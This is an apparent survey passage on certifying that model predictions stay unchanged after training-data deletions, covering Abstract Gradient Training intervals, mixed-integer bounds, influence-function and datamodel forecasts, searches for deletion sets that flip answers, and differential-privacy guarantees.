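The certificates for convex models rely on an objective with a single lowest point, which training approaches from any starting point. A neural network's objective can have many low points, and the one training ends up near depends on the path it took. Deleting an example changes that path from the first batch that contained it, and every later step starts from slightly different parameters. At each training step, Abstract Gradient Training therefore bounds all the values that the parameters could have had after any permitted deletion.

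*Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to deletion and privacy. At the same time, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) developed a version for poisoning. Sosnin and colleagues later combined all three uses in one framework.

Write θ(D) for the parameters that training on a dataset D produces, and f(x, θ) for the label that a model with parameters θ gives to a query x. Wicker and colleagues call a prediction unlearning-safe if

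f(x, θ(D∖R)) = f(x, θ(D)) for every set R of at most k examples from D.

In other words, the prediction is consistent for every possible list of up to k deletions, so k is a deletion budget.

### An interval for every parameter

The method stores two numbers for each parameter, the lowest and the highest value it could have at that point in training. At the start they are equal, because every run begins from the same initial parameters. For each batch of b examples, the method then does the following:

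1. For each example, compute the lowest and highest value that each component of its loss gradient could take while the parameters stay within their current intervals. Clip these values so that they lie between −c and c.
2. For each parameter, add up the b − k largest upper bounds and divide by b − k. This is the highest possible average gradient. The b − k smallest lower bounds give the lowest possible average in the same way.
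3. Subtract the step size times the highest average from the lower end of the parameter's interval, and the step size times the lowest average from the upper end.

After the last batch, the intervals contain all reachable parameters. To check a query, the provider passes it through the network with these intervals in place of fixed parameters, which gives an interval for each label's score. The prediction is unlearning-safe if the lowest possible score of the predicted label is above the highest possible score of every other label.

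The method bounds the gradients with interval arithmetic. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends, and their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their ends. Most networks contain ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. The gradient flows back through a unit only if that unit's input is positive. If the input could be on either side of zero, the method has to allow for both cases.

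Dividing by b − k also covers deletions of fewer than k examples, because they cannot raise the average gradient above the mean of the b − k largest gradients or lower it below the mean of the b − k smallest.

Wicker and colleagues found that a run takes two to four times as long as ordinary training. Each run covers one budget, so a provider needs several runs to find the largest budget at which each prediction stays unchanged. Starting a run after a deletion request arrives would make little sense, because retraining on the remaining data would take less time. The method is useful when the provider runs it during the original training, because it can then use the same intervals for every later query and any deletions within the budget.

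### One step by hand

Suppose a batch has four examples, whose gradients for some parameter are 1.0, 0.2, −0.4 and 0.6, and one of them might be deleted. The average of all four is 0.35. The three largest add up to 1.8 and the three smallest to 0.4, so after at most one deletion the average is between 0.133 and 0.6. If the parameter is 1 and the step size is 0.1, the parameter ends the step between

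1 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.940

1 − 0.1 × 0.133 = 0.987.

Both ends are attainable. Deleting the example with gradient −0.4 gives 0.940, and deleting the one with gradient 1.0 gives 0.987.

The gradients in the next step depend on the parameter. Suppose the model is a single number θ, the four examples have target values of 0, 0.8, 1.4 and 0.4, and the loss is half the squared error. Each gradient is then θ minus the target, which gives the four values above when θ = 1. In the second step, θ is between 0.940 and 0.987, so the first example's gradient is in the same range, and the other three gradients lie in intervals of the same width. The average gradient is now between 0.073 and 0.587, and θ ends up between 0.881 and 0.979.

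The true range after two steps is 0.886 to 0.975, so the interval is now slightly too wide. The difference grows quickly with more steps.

| Training steps | True width of the range of θ | Width of the computed interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.089 | 0.098 |
| 10 | 0.304 | 0.744 |
| 50 | 0.464 | 54.3 |

In real training, a higher θ has a higher gradient and decreases faster, so runs that start apart move closer together. The interval update loses this connection because it subtracts the highest gradient, which belongs to the upper end of the interval, from the lower end. The existing width therefore grows by 10% at each step instead of shrinking by 10%.

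If the model answers "yes" whenever θ is above 0.5, the intervals certify this answer for only the first eight steps, although no single deletion could change it before step 18.

Clipping limits the growth. With c = 1, the average gradient always lies between −1 and 1, so the interval can widen by at most 0.2 per step, or 10 over 50 steps. In this example, clipping at 1 would leave training unchanged because no gradient is larger than that. In a real network, a limit low enough to help usually also slows learning.

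### Why large batches and shallow networks help

With more than one parameter, the method also picks the worst k deletions separately for each one, although a real deletion removes the same examples for all of them. It repeats this choice at every step. All k deleted examples might be in the same batch, so the method allows for k missing examples in each batch. Sosnin and colleagues point out that the bounds therefore hold for up to k deletions per batch, but that a certificate for the whole dataset can still cover only k in total.

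Large batches reduce this problem. In the first step, the highest and lowest possible averages differ by at most

2kc/(b − k).

With k = 50 and c = 1, this is 2 for a batch of 100, which is uninformative because clipping alone already keeps the average between −1 and 1. For a batch of 5,000 it is 0.02. Larger batches also mean fewer steps per pass through the data, so the intervals widen less. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes.

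Depth makes the bounds looser because each layer multiplies one interval by another. If each layer has a single weight between 0.9 and 1.1, the product of the weights is between 0.81 and 1.21 after two layers and between 0.35 and 2.59 after ten. As the intervals widen, more ReLU units could be either on or off, which widens the gradient bounds further.

According to Sosnin and colleagues, interval bounds are loose for cross-entropy, the usual loss function for tasks with many labels, and the guarantees for these tasks are weaker than for regression or binary classification.

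### How many deletions the certificates covered

Wicker and colleagues mainly study privacy, where up to k examples may be removed and up to k arbitrary new ones added. They report better results for deletion alone, because an inserted example could have any gradient up to the clipping limit, while a deletion can only remove a gradient already in the batch. Sosnin and colleagues also found, on 3,000 artificial points, that deletion gave tighter bounds than altering features, altering labels or replacing examples.

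Wicker and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on 3,000 examples to tell apart two clusters of points. They could certify most points for budgets below 150, or 5% of the examples. The certificates covered more of the plane when the clusters were well separated than when they overlapped.

The retinal scan test used a small image network that could already distinguish normal scans from two kinds of abnormal ones. Its dense layer was then trained on a third kind, drusen (deposits under the retina), using 7,754 new scans in batches of 5,000. Half the scans in each batch showed drusen. The deletion budgets were up to five times as large as in the privacy setting. A lower clipping limit allowed more certificates but reduced accuracy on the new scans, which ranged from about 60% to 86% depending on the limit.

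The third test classified 40,000 film reviews as positive or negative. GPT-2, an early language model, converted each review into 768 numbers, and only a small network that took these numbers as input was trained. For a similar share of certified reviews, k was about twice as large for deletion as for privacy. The privacy certificates reached k = 50, so the deletion certificates may have reached about 100, or 0.25% of the reviews. Training took 55 seconds with the intervals and 25 without. The certificates became weaker with each pass through the data, while accuracy rose to almost 80%.

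The hardest test used about 5.5 million American Express customer records to predict who would default. Wicker and colleagues looked for the smallest batch size that let them certify at least 95% of test predictions with k = 50. A four-layer network needed batches of over one million records, so their single pass through the data took about five steps. They set aside the effect on accuracy and treat the result as a reason to look for tighter bounds.

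All four tasks have only two labels, so they avoid the difficulty with cross-entropy over many labels. In the last three, the certificates also allow for deleting only a small part of each batch. In the credit test, for example, the 50 deletions are at most 0.005% of a batch of one million.

Wicker and colleagues measured how many predictions the method can certify. To find out how many unchanged predictions it fails to certify, they would have had to delete examples, retrain, and compare the predictions.

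### What exact bounds would cost

Sosnin and colleagues measured the looseness of the bounds for a different change to the data, a single flipped label. They used 128 points arranged as two interlocking half-moons and a linear classifier with ten parameters, trained for 14 steps. They tried both intervals and mixed-integer programming, where they wrote the whole training run as equations and yes-or-no choices and a solver searched for the lowest and highest value of each parameter.

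| Method | Steps solved together | Total width of the ten intervals | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | 339.7 | 2.2 s |
| Linear approximation | 14 | 207.7 | 157 s |
| Mixed-integer program | 1 | 198.5 | 290 s |
| Mixed-integer program | 5 | 52.2 | 54,634 s |
| Mixed-integer program | 14 | 15.3 | 3,240 s |

The full mixed-integer program took about 1,500 times as long as interval arithmetic, but its intervals were 22 times narrower. Sosnin and colleagues retrained the classifier with every possible flipped label and found that these narrower intervals were exact, since for each end of each interval, some flip moved the parameter to that value. The method still failed to certify a few predictions that no flip would change, because even exact intervals for individual parameters allow combinations of values that no training run produces.

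The mixed-integer program is tighter because a single choice per example applies to every parameter and every step. Sosnin and colleagues give a version for deletions, in which each choice determines whether an example is missing, but the timings above are all for a flipped label. The gap between the two methods may be smaller for deletions, where interval arithmetic tends to work better, and for larger datasets. With batches of 64 and a step size of 5, a single example has a lot of influence.

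At this size, a provider would not need either method for a single deletion, because it could retrain 128 times, once without each example. For any five deletions, though, it would have to consider about 265 million sets. A solver can rule out many sets at once, but the problem it must solve grows with the number of units, the batch size and the number of steps. The solver also cannot represent cross-entropy exactly.

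*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2025) also uses mixed-integer programming to bound the effect of changes to the training data. According to Sosnin and colleagues, an earlier formulation by the same three researchers solves one training step at a time and allows small changes to every example, so it does not cover deletions. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a sound and complete certification method for poisoning, but its experiments achieve both properties together only for small linear models.

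### Compared with a partitioned ensemble

Sosnin and colleagues also compared Abstract Gradient Training, which uses interval arithmetic, with Deep Partition Aggregation, which counts votes from models trained on separate shards. They tested both on MNIST digits with flipped labels. Abstract Gradient Training computed its bounds for a single linear model in a few seconds. The ensemble's 3,000 models took about 20 hours to train and used 3,000 times as much memory, but the ensemble gave stronger guarantees in every case they tested.

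The comparison would be harder to set up for deletions than for label flips. To make the task manageable, Sosnin and colleagues first reduced each image to 32 numbers, using directions computed from the training images. Deleting an image changes these directions, unlike flipping a label, so a provider would have to compute them from outside data.

The deletion itself is also cheaper with the ensemble, because a single model with intervals still needs full retraining.

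### Retraining has to repeat the original run

The certificates assume that retraining repeats the initial parameters, data order and settings of the original run. Ordinary retraining draws new random initial parameters and shuffles the data again, so the new model could lie outside the intervals.

A provider that plans ahead can satisfy the assumptions by storing the random seed, the order of the examples and the settings. Reusing a seed doesn't conflict with exact unlearning, as long as the provider did not choose it using the deleted data. Retraining must also leave the deleted examples' places in the batches empty, so if a batch of 5,000 loses two examples, it has to use the other 4,998. Most training programs would instead fill the gap with two examples from the next batch, changing every later batch.

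Wicker and colleagues mention that one could drop the assumption about order by taking the largest and smallest gradients from the whole dataset at each step. With 40,000 reviews and batches of 20,000, the upper bound would then be calculated as if every batch contained the 20,000 reviews with the largest gradients, so the intervals would widen much faster. If each batch contains the whole dataset, the assumption is unnecessary because the order makes no difference.

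The initial parameters could also be intervals wide enough to include several random starts. But two random starts usually differ in every parameter, so the intervals would be wide before training began. Fixing the starting point is easier, especially for a small network on top of a pretrained one.

The certificates weaken as training continues, so Wicker and colleagues suggest stopping early. The provider should fix the number of steps in advance or choose it using data that nobody can ask to delete.

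The proofs also treat arithmetic as exact. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding. The effect is usually tiny, but a provider would need to allow for it before calling a very close prediction certain.

### Certificates inside shards

Sosnin and colleagues suggest that a single-model service could stay online while deletion requests are pending, as long as it certifies every query and the number of requests stays within the budget. They say this might pose no risk to users' privacy. This is more plausible if the service returns only labels, because scores can still change within their intervals.

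Retraining restores the full budget only if the provider computes new intervals during the retraining. If the budget is 50 and the provider has retrained without 30 examples, the original intervals cover only 20 more deletions.

Wicker and colleagues propose using the certificates inside a sharded ensemble. In SISA training, a model goes offline as soon as someone asks to delete an example from its shard. If a certificate covers the model's vote on a query, the provider can keep counting that vote as unaffected until the shard has more than k pending deletions.

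Wicker and colleagues estimate how many random deletion requests would take all d models of an ensemble offline. The number is on the order of d log d without certificates and at most on the order of kd log(kd) with them. For 20 shards, the expected number is 72 without certificates and would be about 230 if every model could certify its vote against any five deletions.

A vote count fails earlier, once deletions affect more than half of the models. With 20 shards, it takes about 15 random deletions on average to affect an eleventh model. If every shard had a budget of five deletions, it would take about 117 to push an eleventh model over budget.

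These figures are a best case because they assume that every model can certify its vote on the query. Models that are unsure about a query will often fail to certify their votes, and the overall vote is likely to be close on those same queries. Smaller shards also limit the batch size. Splitting the credit records into 20 shards would leave about 277,000 records per model, well below the batch size of one million that a four-layer network needed for a budget of 50. A smaller budget per shard might still work, since the bounds depend mainly on the ratio of k to b.

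The combination also brings back the assumptions about retraining. A model that counts as unaffected because of its certificate has to repeat its original training run, while the other affected models can use new seeds. Wicker and colleagues did not test the combination.

### The size of model reached so far

In the largest models in these experiments, most parameters stay fixed and training changes only a small network on top. In the film-review test, this network has about 77,000 parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-2. The certificates cover deletions from the reviews but not from the text used to train GPT-2, which Wicker and colleagues assume was public and separate from the reviews.

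Later work has used newer language models in the same way. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) use Abstract Gradient Training to bound how much worse a model might perform on new data than on its training data. They trained networks to recognise hate speech from the outputs of Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, which have one to a few billion parameters. The networks had a single hidden layer of 16 units and were trained on 500 examples.

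Computing the bounds for 100 budgets took about two seconds, so a provider with a network this small could easily find the largest budget for each prediction. The bounds covered replaced examples, which are harder to cover than deletions. They loosened with more layers and training steps, and tightened with a lower clipping limit. Deepening the trained part of a model therefore makes the problem much harder, while enlarging the frozen part adds little difficulty.

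*Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended the method to models that predict a number. A provider could then certify that a deletion moves the prediction by no more than some tolerance, such as 1% of a house price. Ghitu and Wicker acknowledge that their bounds apply to fewer models than other private learning methods do.

When only a linear layer on top of a frozen network is trained and the training objective is strongly convex, the previous section's bound on the new optimum is often a better option than Abstract Gradient Training. It needs no fixed seed or order, and it gets tighter as training converges, whereas Abstract Gradient Training's intervals get wider. Abstract Gradient Training is most useful when the trained part has hidden layers or when training stops long before it converges.

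## Estimates of what a deletion would change, and searches for deletions that flip an answer

Existing certificates for neural networks cover only small trained parts. A provider that accepts a forecast instead of a proof can study much larger models, including language models with billions of parameters. Forecasts can also guide a search for deletions that would change an answer.

### The influence of one example

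The classic influence estimate gives each training example i a weight w_i, which multiplies its loss. The weight is 1 in ordinary training and 0 after a deletion. The trained parameters θ minimise the weighted total loss, so the gradient there is zero:

Σ w_i ∇ℓ_i(θ) = 0.

If w_i changes slightly, θ has to move to keep the sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to w_i gives

∇ℓ_i(θ) + H (dθ/dw_i) = 0,

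where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss and measures its curvature. A deletion lowers w_i from 1 to 0. If θ kept moving at its initial rate all the way, it would change by

H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ),

and an output f(θ), such as a score, would change by about ∇f(θ) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ).

On the film site, suppose the loss for a rating y is ½(θ − y)². With ten ratings the curvature is 10, and at the current average of 0.6 the rating of 0.9 has a gradient of 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. Dividing the gradient by the curvature gives an estimated change of −0.03 if that rating is deleted, and so a new average of 0.57. The true value is 0.567. The two differ because the estimate still uses a curvature of 10, although only nine ratings remain.

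The usual estimate for a group is the sum of the individual effects. Suppose three viewers who each rated the film 0.9 ask for deletion. The sum predicts an average of 0.51, so the site would expect to keep recommending the film. The true average is (6 − 2.7)/7 = 0.471, so the site would stop recommending it.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) reduces this error by computing each example's effect with the curvature left after deleting only that example. In a linear model, this means dividing the influence by one minus the leverage, as in the exact formula for ridge regression. For the film site, it gives −0.3/9 = −0.033 per viewer, which is exact for one deletion. For three deletions, it predicts 0.500, which is closer to the true value but still too high.

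They tested both estimates on five two-label tasks with images, emails and sounds, using logistic regression with 512 to 3,294 features and 1,600 to 9,600 training examples. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the examples, either at random or in clusters. The rescaled estimates were close to the results of retraining in almost every case, while the plain ones were usually too small. The two kinds of estimate agreed when there were far more examples than features or when the regularisation was strong.

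In another test, they added a photograph of a car labelled "truck" to the training data and estimated how removing it would change the model's output for the same photograph. The plain estimate was again too small. This is a problem for a provider because deleting an example with high leverage is likely to flip an answer.

### Why adding fails for near-duplicates

Suppose a linear model classifies a film review as positive if its score is above 0.5. Two training reviews each consist of the single word "luminous" and have a target value of 1, and no other review contains the word. With ridge regression and λ = 0.1, the word's weight w minimises 2(1 − w)² + 0.1w², so w = 2/2.1 = 0.952. A query consisting of only that word also scores 0.952.

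| Deleted reviews | True score after retraining | Plain influence estimate | Rescaled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| one | 0.909 | 0.930 | 0.909 |
| both | 0 | 0.907 | 0.866 |

Deleting either review changes little because the other still supports the same weight, but deleting both leaves no evidence about the word, and the label changes. Both estimates miss this because they add the effects of deleting each review while the other is still in the data.

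This case is probably common, because someone who closes an account deletes all their records at once, and those records are likely to resemble one another.

A Newton step gives the correct score of 0 here because it uses the curvature that remains after deleting both reviews. But the provider has to compute it separately for each list of deletions. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that their sum, which takes less computation, stays close to the Newton step if different examples contribute curvature in nearly separate directions. Two identical reviews violate this condition. The clusters in their experiments were presumably less extreme.

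Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for each pair of deleted examples. If δ is the estimated change in the parameters and H_f is the curvature of the output being forecast, the estimate becomes

∇f · δ + ½ δᵀ H_f δ.

They deleted groups of similar examples in six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image network. The correction raised the estimates' rank correlation with retraining by up to 0.67, and some uncorrected estimates had a correlation near zero. The estimates forecast the average loss on test data, not individual answers. The correction also wouldn't help with the two reviews, because the score there is proportional to the weight, so H_f is zero and the error is in δ itself.

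In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) objects that additive methods have an error that extra computation cannot remove. Gunn's method includes higher-order terms, which describe how deletions interact. There are too many of these terms to store, since pairs alone number about n², so the method repeats the training computation many times. Each time, it records how the parameters respond to a different random mixture of changes in the example weights. It later combines these records to predict the effect of any deletion.

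Gunn tested this on microgpt, a minimal language model trained on a list of names, by deleting the 18 names that contain an "x" and forecasting the model's loss on "max". A linear forecast was inaccurate, and getting close to the true loss required higher-order terms. The test used 500 random mixtures, so preparation took at least 500 times as much computation as training. Gunn also proves a bound on the error, which holds with a chosen probability if the higher-order terms shrink fast enough. Measurements on microgpt suggest that they do, but a provider would need to prove this for its own model and query before treating the bound as a certificate.

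### How well forecasts match retraining

Koh and Liang brought influence functions into modern machine learning in 2017. In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi found them fragile in deep networks. The influence-function formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, which is often untrue of a network, and it uses the Hessian, which is too large to compute. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, the Hessian would have about 1.5 × 10^16 entries. Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoid the Hessian. A datamodel is a simple function that predicts a model's output from the list of training examples included, and it is fitted by retraining the model on many random subsets of the data.

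Fitting a datamodel takes a lot of retraining, and reducing it to one score per example can discard much of what it has learned. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), one datamodel's direct forecasts for groups of training examples had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the results of retraining. Summing its individual scores instead lowered the correlation to 0.386.

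Researchers usually measure the accuracy of these estimates with the linear datamodeling score. They remove many random subsets of the training data, retrain after each removal, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs for each query. A score of 1 means the predicted outputs are in exactly the right order, and a score of 0 means the ordering is no better than guessing.

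Random variation between training runs limits this score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained 12,000 ResNet-9 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, using 40 seeds for each of 300 halves. For the median query, the variance between seeds was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of data. Writing λ now for this ratio, even a perfect forecast of the average retrained model has a correlation of only

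1/√(1 + λ)

with a single retrained model, or 0.48 in this case. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, the ratio was 0.39 and the limit is 0.85.

Smaller deletions are harder to detect against this noise. If the effects of individual examples roughly add up, removing a random 1% of the data produces about 1/25 as much variance as removing half. The limit for ResNet-9 would then be about 0.11. A provider that retrains with a new seed may therefore see many answers change for reasons that no analysis of the deleted data could predict.

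*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids this limit by fixing the initial parameters and the order of the data, as Abstract Gradient Training does, and predicting how that particular training run would have ended with different data. It uses the exact derivative of the output with respect to each example's weight instead of the Hessian formula. To compute this derivative, it works backwards from the last training step to the first, adding up how much each example affected the output through each step. The remaining error comes from assuming that the output changes linearly as an example's weight falls from 1 to 0.

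When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, the correlation was 0.96 for ResNet-9, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the ResNet-9 test with ten seeds in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, and also tested a language model with 92 million parameters.

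The table compares these results with two older types of estimate. EK-FAC approximates the Hessian, and Vary and colleagues measured its accuracy on GPT-2. LoGRA compresses the gradients, and *LoRIF* (2026) compares its estimates with 2,550 training runs, most of which left out a single example.

| Method | Model | Randomly deleted | Retraining | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | GPT-2 | half the fine-tuning data | average of five seeds | 0.46 |
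| LoGRA | GPT-2 | one example | same randomness, average of 50 seeds | 0.36 |
| MAGIC, original test | ResNet-9 | 1% | same randomness | 0.96 |
| MAGIC, later test | ResNet-9 | 1% | same randomness | 0.91 |
| MAGIC, later test | ResNet-9 | 5% | same randomness | 0.78 |
| MAGIC, original test | Gemma-2B | 1% of the fine-tuning data | same randomness | 0.97 |
| MAGIC, later test | 92-million-parameter language model | 5% of the fine-tuning data | same randomness | 0.996 |

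The rows are not directly comparable because the deletions and retraining methods differ. In the MAGIC tests on language models, the forecasts cover only the data used for fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model). For Gemma-2B, fine-tuning changed only a small set of added parameters.

MAGIC also needs a separate run for each query, and each run takes three to five times as long as training the model once. As with Abstract Gradient Training, retraining is faster if the provider already knows which examples to delete. MAGIC makes more sense for a few important queries that the provider knows in advance, because one run per query produces forecasts for any later list of deletions.

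Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by analysing weighted mixtures of queries. With 50 backward runs for 500 queries, the correlation after removing 1% of the data was 0.34 for ResNet-9 and 0.39 for the language model. With 100 runs, it rose to 0.45 and 0.55. Sharing the runs therefore loses much of MAGIC's accuracy.

The forecasts also require the trained model to respond smoothly to small changes in the example weights, which many standard training procedures do not ensure. Ilyas and Engstrom sometimes solve this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as a fixed starting point. The forecasts then leave out the influence of the data used in those first steps.

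To know whether a label will change, the provider needs a forecast whose error is smaller than the query's margin, which even a high correlation doesn't guarantee. The older estimates that Ilyas and Engstrom tested were off by an order of magnitude or more, whereas MAGIC's predicted losses were close to the true values. But these tests removed examples at random, so they provide little evidence of how accurate MAGIC would be if a group of near-duplicates were deleted.

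### Searching for a set that flips the answer

A provider can also start from an answer and look for a small set of deletions that would change it. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, do this for logistic regression with two labels. Their basic method estimates how far deleting each training example would move the query's predicted probability towards the other label, and sorts the examples by that estimate, largest first. It then adds examples to the set in that order until the estimated changes add up to enough to move the probability across the decision threshold.

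An improved version takes a Newton step to approximate the model without that set, recalculates the effects and looks within the set for a smaller one. It repeats this until it can't find one, which takes 2.3 passes on average. For film reviews represented by word counts, this reduced the average set from 247 examples to 151.

Yang and colleagues then removed each set and retrained. They tested five tasks, representing the texts by word counts or by the output of BERT, an early language model. Each cell below gives the word-count result first and the BERT result second.

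| Task | Average size of the sets | Queries with a set found | Queries whose label changed after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 151 / 303 | 78% / 79% | 78% / 72% |
| Essay grades | 134 / 135 | 12% / 9% | 11% / 8% |
| Emotions | 345 / 327 | 91% / 83% | 91% / 71% |
| Hate speech | 415 / 239 | 67% / 53% | 60% / 44% |
| Tweets | 177 / 569 | 99% / 90% | 91% / 68% |

Deleting most of the sets changed the label, but for tweets with BERT features about a quarter of them did not. Some sets were tiny. The model misclassified one positive film review as negative because of a single training review that also mentioned sex and drugs. Yang and colleagues also found small sets that flipped some highly confident predictions, so a provider can't identify fragile answers by confidence alone.

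Economists had developed a similar search earlier. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) looked for small parts of a dataset whose removal would reverse a study's conclusion. They reversed some results from high-profile economics studies by removing less than 1% of the sample, even where the usual measures of statistical uncertainty were small. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the approach to studies of gene activity and notes that the approximation is most accurate when the removed set is small.

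Rankings of language models can be even more sensitive. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who compare answers by two models, and a statistical model converts the votes into a score for each language model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, moved GPT-4-0125-preview into first place ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview. In those votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to two much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Such surprising losses have a large effect on the scores, and the two leading models must have had nearly equal scores.

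### What a successful or failed search proves

If retraining without a set of m examples changes a prediction, no sound method can certify that prediction for a deletion budget of m or more. This holds even if the forecast used to find the set was rough. Broderick and colleagues use the same logic when they rerun an analysis without the selected data. The change they observe is an exact lower bound on the worst change that removing that much data could cause.

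For a neural network, the provider has to repeat the original random choices in this check, or compare many runs with and without the set, because a new seed could otherwise have caused the flip. Finding a set that flips the prediction rules out only a guarantee that covers every set of that size. The prediction may still stay the same after the pending deletions.

A failed search does not prove that a prediction is stable. For essay grades, the search found no flipping set for about 90% of the queries. Many of those predictions may be stable, but the search could also have missed sets because its estimates were wrong. In the example with two identical reviews, the plain estimate of the score after deleting both is 0.907, above the threshold of 0.5. The basic search would therefore find no flipping set, although deleting two reviews is enough to flip the prediction.

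A certificate and a search together bound the number of deletions a prediction can withstand. If a certificate covers any three deletions and a search finds a set of 20 that is confirmed to flip the prediction, the true limit is between 3 and 19. When this range is narrow, the certified number is close to the true limit.

### Sorting queries before trying a certificate

A provider could use estimates to decide which queries to try to certify. For a known list of deletions, it would add up their estimated effects and compare the total with the query's margin. For a deletion budget of k, it would add up the k most harmful effects instead. The provider would leave queries with a large predicted change until retraining and try to certify the rest.

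If the provider still requires a certificate for every answer it releases early, errors in the sorting can only waste computing time or make users wait unnecessarily, not produce a wrong answer. Sorting helps little if the certificate is as quick to compute as a vote count, but it could help with slower methods, such as following every possible split in a decision tree.

The sorting would have to be very accurate to be worthwhile. Suppose a provider could certify 9,500 of 10,000 queries, each attempt takes ten seconds, and a query without a certificate waits ten minutes for retraining. A sorting rule that flags 90% of the uncertifiable queries and 2% of the certifiable ones saves 640 attempts, or just under two hours of computing. But it also makes 190 queries wait unnecessarily, for a total of about 32 hours. If a second of computing counts as much as a second of waiting, the rule is worthwhile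 only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 0.08% of the certifiable queries, even if computing the estimates takes no time.

It would be safer to use the estimates only to set the order in which the provider tries to certify queries. The provider could start with the most promising queries and still attempt the others when it has time. It could also try a quick certificate on queries that look stable and save a slower, tighter one for those whose predicted change is close to the margin.

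A provider that relied on estimates instead of certificates would need to test how often the estimates miss a changed answer. If a deletion changes 1% of answers and the provider accepts one outdated answer in 10,000, the estimates may miss at most 1% of the changed answers. To show this with 95% confidence, the provider would need about 300 independent examples of changed answers without a single miss, which means checking roughly 30,000 answers against retrained models. One retrained model can be used to check many answers, but the estimates' errors on them may be related because they share the same deletion, so the test would need many different deletions.

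The published correlations do not provide this miss rate. Yang and colleagues measured how often a predicted flip was real, but not how many real flips their search missed. A miss rate measured on random deletions might also understate the misses when someone deletes a whole account of similar records.

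## Guarantees that hold only with some probability

Influence estimates have no guarantee, and the neural-network certificates assume that retraining repeats the original random choices. A provider can avoid both problems by adding enough randomness to training that no example can greatly change the probability of any outcome. The provider can then prove how likely each label is after retraining, even with new random choices, but cannot be sure which label the retrained model will give.

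### Differential privacy

Training on a dataset D can produce many models, some more likely than others. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set E of models,

Pr[the model from D is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[the model from D′ is in E] + δ.

Sosnin and colleagues give DP-SGD as the main example of private training. DP-SGD limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients in each batch.

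For datasets that differ in k examples, we can apply the inequality k times. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, state the result. The factor becomes e^(kε) and the slack becomes

δ_k = δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

To apply this to a query, let E be the set of all models that give it the label b. If training on the full data produces such a model with probability p_b, then after any k deletions the probability is at most

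e^(kε) p_b + δ_k.

Suppose there are two labels, ε = 0.1, δ = 0, and the rival label has probability 0.2. After any nine deletions, the rival's probability is at most 0.2 × e^0.9 = 0.492, so the winning label is still the most likely one. After ten, the bound is 0.544, which is above one half and no longer guarantees this. The same bounds hold with more labels if all the rivals together have probability 0.2, because E can be the set of all models that predict any label except the winner.

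The table shows how many deletions this argument covers when δ = 0.

| Probability of all rival labels now | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 23 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 39 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 62 | 12 | 6 |

A small δ has little effect on the deletion limit. In the example, the limit stays at nine with a δ of 0.00001 and falls to eight with a δ of 0.001.

Reducing ε helps only up to a point, because it requires more noise and noisier models agree less often. If halving ε to 0.05 raised the rival's probability from 0.2 to 0.35, the guarantee would cover seven deletions instead of nine. Xie and colleagues found this trade-off in federated learning, where many users train a shared model without uploading their data. Moderate privacy increased the number of malicious users a prediction could withstand, but very strong privacy reduced it.

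### The most likely label and the next model's label

The guarantee applies to the most likely label over many training runs, but a provider usually retrains once. In the example, the retrained model could give the rival label with probability 0.49 after nine deletions, and the guarantee would still hold.

The current model's answer also comes from a single run. Even without any deletion, two independent runs would disagree on this query 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). After nine deletions, the chance that a new run disagrees with the current one could be as high as 49.5%. To keep the rival label's probability below 1% after nine deletions, it would have to be below 0.4% now.

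The neural-network certificates of Wicker and colleagues rule out the 49% case, but only for retraining that repeats the original random choices.

A provider could instead train many models and return the label they predict most often. The guarantee would then apply to the returned label, except for errors in estimating the label probabilities from a limited number of models.

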